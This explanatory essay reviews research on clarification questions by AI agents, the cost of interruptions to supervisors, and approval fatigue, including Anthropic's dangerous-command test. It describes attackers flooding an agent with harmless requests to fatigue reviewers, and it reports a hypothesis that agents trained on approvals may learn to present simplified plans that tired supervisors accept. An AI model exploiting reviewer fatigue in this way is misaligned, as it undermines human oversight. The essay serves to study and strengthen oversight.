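The experiment used 84 task variants from *LHAW*, drawn from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use software tools, TheAgentCompany contains office work in a simulated company, and SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing real software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three benchmarks, while DeepSeek V3.2 worked only on MCP-Atlas.

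For each model and task, the researchers measured the average number of actions the agent took with full instructions. They then supplied the missing fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. In two further conditions, the agent had the fact from the start or never received it. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 6,048 runs. A case is one model working on one task variant, and the table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

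| Benchmark and missing information (cases) | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal (65) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input (50) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
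| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, answering an agent's question about the goal 10% of the way through a task raises success from 0.40 to 0.78, almost as high as with full instructions. By 70% of the way through, an answer no longer raises success. One task asks for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The user wants CSV, a plain table format, but agents that don't know this produce JSON, a format meant for programs. When the answer came halfway through, two of three models had to discard 3 to 5 actions to switch. All three had already finished in the wrong format by the time an answer came at 90%.

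An answer about inputs loses its value more gradually. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can look through the database, and some of what it learns is still useful when the answer arrives. Gulati and colleagues conclude that such an answer helps until about halfway through the task.

These curves rest on very few cases. For goals on MCP-Atlas, the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 means 9 successes instead of 14 in 18 cases, and several of those cases are the same task given to different models. An answer about an input 30% or 50% of the way through adds about one success in 28. The researchers found a statistically significant gain only for goals and constraints whose absence makes the task fail, and only up to 30% of the way through.

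The pattern is weaker on the other benchmarks. On TheAgentCompany, an answer about the goal did not help at any point, but the tasks were so hard that even full instructions raised success only to 0.20. In the constraint tests on that benchmark, agents scored zero in every condition. In the constraint tests on MCP-Atlas, agents did no better with full instructions than without them, so an answer could not help.

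On SWE-Bench Pro, answers helped even when they came 90% of the way through a task. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that deferring any type of clarification past the midpoint makes performance worse than never asking. The full results cover eleven combinations of benchmark and missing information, each tested with an answer at 70% and at 90%. Compared with no answer, performance was better in 12 of these 22 tests, the same in 4 and worse in 6. The largest fall, from 0.60 to 0.40, comes from a group of only five cases. According to the paper's discussion, clarification also has no sharp cut-off after which it becomes useless.

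Late answers may be less of a problem for code because an agent can usually edit what it has written. The design of the experiment also matters, because some software tasks took a single action with full instructions, and for those all five "times" were the first action. The results for late answers on SWE-Bench Pro therefore include some answers that were not late.

Even when a late answer lets the agent complete the task, the agent may already have done unnecessary work. In TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that did not appear in the fully instructed run rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through the run to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits on unnecessary work because some of the extra exploration was useful.

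Gulati and colleagues also argue that the timing depends more on the task than on the model. In TheAgentCompany, the models' results had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings. But these correlations compare success rates, so they would also be high if the models found the same tasks difficult. Timing also had almost no effect on that benchmark, so there was little effect for the models to agree on.

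Despite these objections, an agent should still confirm what the supervisor wants produced before it does much work, but it can spend a while looking for missing data before asking for it. HiL-Bench shows that many gaps are invisible at the start, which makes this advice hard to follow completely.

### How often agents ask when the choice is theirs

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask questions at any point, 100 for each of three models, on seven office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude's 50%. If the MCP-Atlas curve applies, both came too late for an answer about the goal to help much.

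The paper calls these sessions unscripted, but the agents' instructions included the warning "This task may be missing critical information" and a direction to ask for any missing details. Without that prompting, the models would presumably have asked even less, which makes Gemini's silence more striking.

It's also not obvious that GPT-5.2 "over-asked", as the paper puts it, because every task in the study had something missing, and asking in about half of such sessions could easily be too little. Whether a question was unnecessary depends on whether the gap was harmless. *LHAW* tested this by running agents on its 285 task variants. It found that models differed most in the quality of their questions, in how often they asked unnecessarily, and in whether they misread the replies. Gulati and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 gained the least per question in that study too, and that the Gemini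 models asked too little.

In the 300 sessions, GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Claude but completed only 3% of its tasks, compared with Claude's 11%. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than the number. Their set-up makes this unlikely, because the simulated user gave the missing facts in reply to any question, however vague. The difference more likely reflects how well each model handled the office software.

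Records of real use give a different picture. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, but interruptions rose more slowly than questions. Anthropic shows the rates in a chart, and Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. That would be about one question every six turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

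Not all of these stops were clarification questions in the sense used here. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of stops by their cause:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
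| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The first and third reasons, which together account for 48%, concern what the supervisor wants. The last is a permission request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Some of those interruptions probably answered questions the agent should have asked.

More experienced users let the agent act without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent and its users were both changing over those months, so these figures don't isolate the effect of fewer interventions.

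Claude asks more questions on more complex tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks also have more places to go wrong, so an agent without that sense would ask more often too. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The records contain no list of questions worth asking, so nobody can calculate precision or recall from them.

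The length of a turn affects how much a question disrupts the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which suggests that most users were still at their screens and could answer quickly. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and a user who has left an agent alone for that long is probably doing something else.

### Simulated answers and real ones

The supervisors in HiL-Bench, *LHAW* and the 300 sessions were all simulated. They answered at once, had no other work to interrupt, and answered the tenth question as carefully as the first. These studies can therefore show how much the answers help an agent, but they leave out most of the delay, interruption and fatigue that questions would cause with human supervisors.

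Real people also give less complete answers than simulated operators. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and compared them with sessions that used an ordinary simulated operator. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated operator's replies.

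When the agent worked with people, 32.9% of its first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 48.5% when it worked with the simulated operator. After revisions, the figures were 7.6% with people and 6.1% with the simulated operator. A simulated operator can therefore make an agent look worse at first and slightly better in the end. A benchmark that reports only final success may also not show how many rounds of correction a person had to go through.

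If people left out the needed fact as often when answering a direct question, an agent would have to ask 1.75 times on average to get it (1 divided by 0.57). In the coding task, getting the fact would then take almost 9 minutes instead of 5. Asking would still save time at the doubtful points, where an answer is worth 18 minutes.

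## What an interruption costs the supervisor

In the coding task, the supervisor takes 3 minutes to get back into other work after a question asked on its own. That number is invented, and the right policy depends on it. If answering still takes 2 minutes, the agent should ask about all 20 points when returning to work takes less than 1 minute, only about the 5 doubtful ones when it takes between 1 and 16 minutes, and about none when it takes longer.

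### What happens when a question arrives

An interruption starts when the supervisor notices an alert, and people tend to react to alerts quickly. Avrahami and Hudson found in 2006 that people responded to 92% of instant messages within 5 minutes, and that half of the responses came within 15 seconds.

An agent's question alerts the supervisor, who then leaves the current task to answer it. Psychologists call the short gap between the alert and the switch the interruption lag. The supervisor can use this time to save a document or decide what to do next on returning.

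The supervisor, who may have delegated the job hours ago, then has to work out what the agent has done since and why its question matters. At 250 words a minute, reading 500 words would take up the full 2 minutes in the coding task, leaving no time to think. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about working with Claude, some reported spending more time on tasks with its help than without it. One reason they gave was the effort of understanding code they had not written. The supervisor can answer the agent and return to the original task only after catching up.

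The resumption lag is usually measured from the end of the interruption to the first action on the original task. Altmann and Trafton's 2002 memory-for-goals model explains this delay. In the model, each goal is an item in memory with a level of activation, and the most active goal guides what the person does. While the supervisor deals with the agent's question, the old goal fades and the new one takes over. To resume, the supervisor has to retrieve the old goal in competition with more recent ones. Cues such as a half-written sentence on the screen make it easier to retrieve.

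People also recall a task piece by piece, because each detail they recover makes the next one easier to recall. In one laboratory task, people's responses sped up smoothly over the first ten actions after an interruption, which took about 15 seconds. Measuring only the delay before the first action therefore underestimates the lost time, since the second and third actions are still slow.

The 15-second figure, which is far less than 3 minutes, comes from a laboratory task with little context to recover. A supervisor who was halfway through planning a database has much more to recall and may have to reread some of it, so the figure doesn't justify asking about everything.

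### Mistakes after a few seconds away

Interruptions also do more than take up time. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) measured how often 300 students lost their place while repeating seven steps in the order spelled by the word UNRAVEL. Each step was a simple choice about what was on the screen. At U, they said whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at R, whether one was red or yellow. After every six steps on average, a box appeared and they had to copy a few characters into it.

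Copying four characters took students 4.4 seconds on average. Immediately afterward, they did the wrong step in the sequence 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. When they copied only two letters, which took 2.8 seconds, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. That is roughly one extra sequence error for every 25 longer interruptions and one for every 43 shorter ones. Errors in the choices themselves did not increase, so the students were still paying attention and had only lost their place.

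The interruptions slowed responses only slightly. After the longer interruption, a correct response took 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73, and the shorter one caused no reliable delay. Someone who measured only response time would have concluded that these interruptions did almost no harm.

Students also made different mistakes when interrupted. Without an interruption, they were more likely to skip a step than to repeat the one they had just done, but after the longer interruptions, repeating was more common. A supervisor who answers an agent while working through a list of payments might therefore pay someone twice.

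The students could lose their place unusually easily in this task, because nothing on the screen showed which step they were on. Altmann and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly found the opposite, long delays and no extra errors, and suggest that richer displays let people work out their place before resuming. If so, a supervisor with a visible checklist will mainly lose time, while one who keeps the sequence in memory will make more mistakes.

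### Working faster under more stress

Interruptions don't always slow people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager returning from vacation and answer three sets of 12 emails. Participants answered one set without interruption. During the other two, an experimenter playing the manager's boss telephoned or sent instant messages about every two minutes. The boss's questions concerned human resources in one set, such as how many employees were in the department that day, and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 people.

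The first three rows of the table are measurements, and the last five are participants' own ratings on a scale from 1 to 20.

| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, excluding interruptions | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress | 6.92 | 9.46 | 9.13 |
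| Frustration | 4.73 | 6.63 | 6.48 |
| Time pressure | 11.02 | 12.69 | 12.17 |
| Effort | 9.50 | 11.04 | 11.52 |
| Mental workload | 10.02 | 10.83 | 11.50 |

Interrupted participants finished the emails about 10% faster. Mark and colleagues think the participants sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. They acknowledge that participants may have been slow just after each question and then more than made up for it, so the result does not rule out a resumption lag.

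The interruptions did not save time overall either. They came every two minutes, about ten in each set, and participants spent 2.2 to 2.5 minutes less on the emails. The whole session therefore took longer unless they dealt with each interruption in less than about 15 seconds. Part of the saving came from writing less. The researchers found that quality did not suffer, but they judged it by counting slips such as typos and misspelled names and by scoring politeness. They don't report whether the emails answered the questions well.

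Other studies disagree about whether interruptions reduce the quality of work. The Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity* describes a George Mason University study in which interruptions lowered the overall quality of people's work. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, interrupted participants chose as well as others overall, apparently by relying on what they remembered of the earlier information. The effect probably depends on how much a person has to keep in mind, so interrupting a supervisor who is drafting a long argument would do more harm than interrupting one who is comparing two quotes.

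The stress ratings are the clearest result of the email experiment, but they come from about 20 minutes of interrupted work, and Mark and colleagues could not say whether people would get used to the interruptions. *The Cost of Email Use in the Workplace* (2016) followed 40 information workers for two working weeks, using computer logs, biosensors and daily surveys. The more time people spent on email, the higher their stress and the less productive they felt, partly because they found it hard to focus. This suggests that the strain doesn't simply fade with time, although hectic days may produce both more email and more stress. The workers also judged their own productivity, and the email experiment shows that people can feel worse while working faster.

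### Where the 23 minutes come from

Gloria Mark's email experiment does not support the popular claim, usually credited to her, that people need about 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption. The closest number in the experiment is 22.77 minutes, the time people took to do the emails without interruptions.

The more likely origin is her earlier fieldwork, which she discussed in interviews, including one with Gallup. According to the New York Times Magazine's *Meet the Life Hackers* (2005), her student Victor Gonzalez spent more than 1,000 hours watching employees at two technology firms on the American West Coast. He noted how often they were interrupted and how long they worked on each task.

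An observer of this kind can record when someone leaves a task and when they return to it. That interval includes everything the person did in between, such as dealing with the interruption, finishing another job or going to lunch, so it is much longer than the resumption lag, which starts only when the person turns back to the task. An average also depends on how the researcher treats tasks that nobody resumed that day, which made up nearly a quarter of interrupted tasks in Mark's fieldwork. Employees also caused some of the delay themselves, since Mark told Gallup that people interrupt themselves about as often as others interrupt them.

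The supervisor spends most of the 23 minutes on other useful work, so an agent in the coding task should not treat all of it as lost time. If it did, it would count each question as taking 25 minutes and never ask anything. The true loss is hard to estimate, but the agent should keep asking about the doubtful points unless that loss exceeds 16 minutes.

### Better moments and useful questions

If interruptions do harm because the supervisor has to retrieve a suspended goal, they should do less harm when the supervisor has just finished something and has little to retrieve. The UNRAVEL experiment weakly supports this. Interruptions at the end of the word, a natural break, caused the smallest increase in mistakes on the next step. However, students also slowed down most at that point, so they may have just been more careful. With the shorter interruptions, the harm did not differ reliably between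 steps.

The supervisor can create a small break by writing down the next step in their current task before opening the question. This works only if the alert leaves time for it. A message in a corner of the screen does, but a phone call hardly does. An agent can also hold a question until a better moment, though it will then get the answer later.

In an earlier field study by Mark and others, office workers said that interruptions about their current task were useful and that interruptions about something else were disruptive. But in the email experiment, on-topic questions about human resources affected performance as much as off-topic questions about hot dogs, and participants rated both equally stressful.

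This is weaker evidence against useful questions than it looks. Knowing how many people were in the department that day did not help anyone answer the emails, so the experiment tested whether a question on the same topic was less disruptive, not whether a helpful one was. Mark and colleagues note that Czerwinski, Cutrell and Horvitz (2000) found that interruptions helped when they closely matched the task. Gillie and Broadbent (1989) found that interruptions requiring mental processes similar to those of the task were disruptive.

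The two findings are compatible. Suppose a supervisor is writing a company's refund policy, and an agent building the online shop asks how to refund a customer who paid with a gift card. If the policy doesn't cover this, the question reveals a gap in the supervisor's own work, and the answer may be worth much more than the rework it saves the agent. A question about shipping rules at the same moment wouldn't help with the policy, and the supervisor could easily mix the two up because they involve similar language and reasoning.

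An interruption may even improve attention when the work is monotonous. Altmann and colleagues cite research by Ariga and Lleras in which people's performance on a long, repetitive task declined, apparently because they got used to it, and an interruption made them engage with it again. Watching an agent that rarely goes wrong is also monotonous, so a question may help a supervisor who has been doing it for an hour.

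### People who supervise agents

Participants in these experiments worked in short sessions and had to respond at once. A supervisor of agents can often finish a paragraph first, so the experiments overstate the cost for supervisors in that respect. They also understate it, because the questions were self-contained and nobody had to find out what another worker had been doing for the past hour.

More capable agents may interrupt the supervisor less often for the same amount of work, but leave more actions to catch up on each time. In the 2025 survey report, Anthropic found that its coding agent completed about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

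Research on people who supervise several agents is recent and relies heavily on self-reports. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. The study combined internal company data with interviews of 17 employees, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. One interviewee described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

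*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites an engineer's complaint from the study that agents present their requests with equal alarm, as if an unopened juice box were as serious as a bleeding finger. A supervisor can't tell from the alert whether a request deserves attention. Even a trivial question takes time, because the supervisor has to notice it, leave the current task and read enough to see that it could have waited.

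The internal data are less subjective but don't measure interruptions directly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for human input. This figure measures the agents' time and is little evidence of how hard their supervisors were working. The input could also be anything, including a new instruction or a review of finished work. Hochstein observes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, a long wait may be harmless.

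The study also found a rise in "meta-work", which means managing agents instead of doing the task oneself. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relies on an article in the Guardian, instead says that employees spend 22% of their time on it. These claims differ because sessions vary in length and people do other things at work. Meta-work also includes planned activities such as writing specifications and reviewing agents' performance, so neither version of the figure is an estimate of time lost to questions.

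Anthropic sells these agents, and *Bot Mutiny* reports that outside researchers doubted the study's motives and framing. Anthropic also uses agents unusually heavily, so its results may not apply to other companies. Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. *The Botsitter Economy* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes a survey of 6,000 digital workers by Glean, which sells workplace AI software. The workers spent an average of 6.4 hours a week, or 16% of a 40-hour week, managing AI, which included supplying background information, correcting mistakes and moving between tools. This figure doesn't show how tiring they found the work.

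People are also unreliable judges of how AI affects their time. Anthropic's 2025 report cites research by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped up their work on familiar code. Employees who say that agents' questions wreck their concentration may also be overestimating or underestimating the effect. Their reports are good evidence of strain, which matters in itself, but we can't use them to replace the invented 3 minutes with a real number.

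Resumption lag can't be measured for some supervisors, because it assumes a main task to which the person returns. Someone who spends the day directing six agents may go straight from one agent's question to another's, with no work of their own in between. Such a supervisor loses little time resuming but has to rebuild a different agent's context for every answer. In the coding task, the 3 minutes would shrink towards zero and the 2 minutes would grow, and batching questions would save time only if they came from the same agent.

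## Why people answer frequent requests less carefully

Real people tend to look less closely at a request the more often they have seen one like it, whereas the supervisor in the coding task answers the twentieth question as carefully as the first.

### Habituation and other reasons for a quick yes

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory from 1970. People form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. When a similar warning appears, the brain unconsciously compares it with the model, and they pay less attention if the two match. Attention partly recovers after a break, because the model fades, and when the warning looks different, because it no longer matches the model.

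Approval fatigue is habituation to permission requests and, despite its name, need not involve tiredness. Tired people respond less well to everything, including things they have never seen before. Other people trust the machine too much and may accept each request even after reading it, a tendency that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls automation bias.

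A supervisor may also reasonably decide to stop checking. Suppose it takes half a minute to read a permission request properly, this catches every harmful action, and each harmful action would take 60 minutes to repair. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one request in 120 is harmful. If one in 1,000 is harmful, checking all 1,000 takes 500 minutes and saves 60 minutes of repairs. But if a harmful action would destroy 6,000 minutes of work, the cut-off falls to one in 12,000, so at the same rate of harm the supervisor should read every request.

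These causes need different remedies. Redesigning the requests can restore attention lost to habituation, but it won't make a supervisor more careful if they have correctly concluded that checking isn't worth the time.

That calculation also assumes nobody chooses when the harmful request arrives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. An attacker could have an agent send dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one, so a long harmless record would not justify checking the next request less carefully.

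### Warnings on students' phones

Vance and colleagues studied 102 students who used their own Android phones over 15 weekdays. Each day, the students downloaded and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and quizzed them to check that they knew the list.

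The students saw 7,248 warnings, fewer than five per student per day, and 2,695 of these contained a forbidden request. They rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. The rejection rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings changed appearance each time.

The 21-point gap between the groups is good evidence of habituation. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so both groups faced the same risks and had the same reasons to be tired or trusting. The smaller fall in the second group is harder to explain. Rejecting an app meant finding another one, and students who had installed a few forbidden apps without harm may have decided that the rule didn't matter.

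In the study's statistical model, each further warning cut the odds of a correct rejection by about 2.7% when the design stayed the same and by about 1.2% when it changed. After 71 warnings, the average number over the three weeks, an unchanging design would lower the chance of a correct rejection from 89% to 54%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of a correct rejection, though this estimate is imprecise, and breaks did not prevent the overall decline.

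A smaller experiment controlled for tiredness. On five consecutive days, 15 people viewed 260 images of warnings and ordinary software in a brain scanner. Most images were repeated, but 20 each day were new. Tiredness would weaken the response to new images too, so the researchers used those responses as a baseline. Brain activity and eye movements showed declining attention to the repeated warnings, and the decline was smaller when the warnings changed appearance.

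### Reminders in the doctor's office

The evidence for habituation is weaker in clinical software, which also interrupts people with repeated messages. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

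For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats, meaning the same reminder about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits per year made no measurable difference. This is evidence against tiredness as the explanation, although a yearly total is a poor measure of how tired a clinician was at a given time.

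Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by tracking responses to six new reminders. If repetition reduces attention, clinicians should accept a new reminder often at first and then less over time. Only the flu vaccine reminder followed this pattern, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The researchers suggest instead that people respond according to how often an alert proves useful, so a clinician who sees many useless reminders learns to dismiss them.

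Six reminders is a small number compared with the more than 4,000 that these clinicians typically received each year. They may therefore have already been paying less attention to reminders in the old format when a new one appeared. *The Fog of Warnings*, a set of three experiments, supports this possibility because it found that habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

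The link between more reminders and lower acceptance doesn't prove that doctors became careless, because a patient with several illnesses triggers more reminders and also gives a doctor more good reasons to override them. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses but could not judge whether each override was right.

Timing may explain some of the dismissals. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Most reminders in the New York records also appeared at that moment.

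Clinicians overrode 87.9% of a reminder's repeats when they had overridden it the first time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. An agent that forgets an answer and asks again takes up the supervisor's time, gains no new information, and may teach the supervisor that its questions are not worth reading.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested people's attention to an agent's requests and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

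143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. An automated reviewer stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The overall figure is plausible because unrelated research found a similar one. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 online study by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession. When its contents changed, 14% noticed immediately. In a 2014 follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed immediately by two-thirds, which is similar to the fall from 17% to 5%.

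Fading attention within a session explains only a small part of the testers' failure, though, because even early on they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may have brought habits from earlier work with agents, and others may not have recognised the danger. They are "professional testers" in Anthropic's text but "paid developers" in the chart that the blogger Simon Willison describes, so it is hard to know how much experience they had with such commands.

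The participants were also paid to finish a coding exercise in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk, so approving everything quickly may have been a reasonable choice. People working on their own projects might be more careful, which makes the 13.6% a doubtful estimate of how often they would stop a dangerous command.

The fall from 17% to 5% could have occurred without anyone's attention changing. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the dangerous command appeared, or whether it assigned session lengths at random. Testers who quickly approve everything get through more requests, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached 50.

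Suppose careful testers always stop 40% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always stop 2%. If careful testers make up 40% of the people tested early and 8% of those tested late, the overall rate falls from 17% to 5% even though no tester becomes less careful. The randomised phone study makes some real decline likely, but it doesn't show how much of this decline is real.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making automated review the default there, so it has a reason to prefer an experiment in which human reviewers do badly. The company also doesn't report how many testers were in the early and late groups. If the late group had 100 people, the 5% would be five people.

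### Why users reject more plans than commands

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. The company interprets this as a sign that users examine plans more closely and approve many commands by reflex. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission requests, so the rejection rate more than halved in under five months. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests.

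Careful reviewers can still have a low rejection rate. If 3% of requests should be rejected, a perfect reviewer will reject 3%. The testers' 13.6% is more informative because it covers only commands they should have stopped.

Plans also give people more to object to. If users object to 3% of individual steps, and a plan contains 16 independent steps that are equally likely to be wrong, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%. The whole gap could therefore arise even if users read commands and plans with the same care.

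Users may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach. The rejection then gives the agent information it could have requested with a clarification question, but it doesn't show that the users would have spotted a dangerous step.

A plan is easier to judge than a single command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes are among the most informative things agents show for approval, but most permission requests are a raw one-line command. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), an action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it.

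*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports counted under both. The paper gives the example of the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Habituation does not explain why users missed the danger when they saw no request or an uninformative one. The number of requests still mattered, because users turned them off to avoid answering hundreds per session.

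### When approval becomes routine

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make careful supervision harder the longer people do it, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". People make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and they do not easily switch to deliberate thinking mid-task. A supervisor who has approved 60 harmless commands is therefore badly prepared to assess the 61st carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners likewise described clicking through familiar prompts.

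Over a longer period, supervisors may also lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work, because they no longer practise them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which automating more of the work leaves operators less prepared to step in when the machine fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes and train agents on them, the agents may learn to present confident, simplified plans that a tired person will accept. Such plans would make people even less likely to read carefully, and the next round of approvals would be even less informative.

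This position paper reports no new experiment, and some of its claims are better supported than others. In the phone study, people's attention to repeated warnings faded over weeks, but partly recovered after a day's break, which suggests that some of the loss is temporary. The study doesn't show that anyone became less skilled. To test for a lasting loss of skill, researchers would need to follow the same supervisors for months and regularly check their work without the agent.

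People might also learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. Despite this difference, people can still adapt by changing how they supervise. In Anthropic's records, experienced users let more actions through but also interrupted more often. They may have stopped reading every request and started watching for signs of trouble instead.

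Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring attention by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the supervisor catches them. This is better evidence than a high approval rate, because the planted request is known to be wrong. The test doesn't show why a supervisor missed an error, though, since a habituated supervisor and one who had reasonably stopped checking would both let it through. Each planted error also uses some of the attention the employer wants to protect.

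### Whether fewer requests help

If people review requests better when they see fewer of them, a filter that approves most requests automatically could improve safety even if it makes mistakes. To illustrate this with Anthropic's two rates, though not as a prediction, suppose the supervisor stops 17% of dangerous commands when requests are rare and 5% after a long series, and that any command the filter doesn't send to the supervisor runs.

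If the filter passes on a fraction f of the dangerous commands, the supervisor stops 0.17f of them all. This equals the unfiltered 5% when

f = 5/17 ≈ 0.29

The filter can therefore miss 71% of the dangerous commands, and the supervisor will still stop as many as they would late in an unfiltered session. If the filter forwards 90% of them, the supervisor stops about 15% of all dangerous commands, three times as many as without the filter.

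The result depends on how much of the fall from 17% to 5% comes from fading attention. If the same people's rate would have fallen only from 17% to 11%, the filter must pass 65% of dangerous commands on to them to break even. If their attention didn't fade at all, every dangerous command the filter misses makes safety worse.

In this illustration, the supervisor approves 83% of dangerous commands even with a perfect filter, so reducing the number of requests is not enough. However, the supervisor might catch more than 17% of them, because a filter can also make each request more worth reading. If 2 commands in 1,000 are dangerous and a filter passes on 20 requests that include both, one request in ten should be rejected, which gives a supervisor who had sensibly stopped checking a reason to start again.

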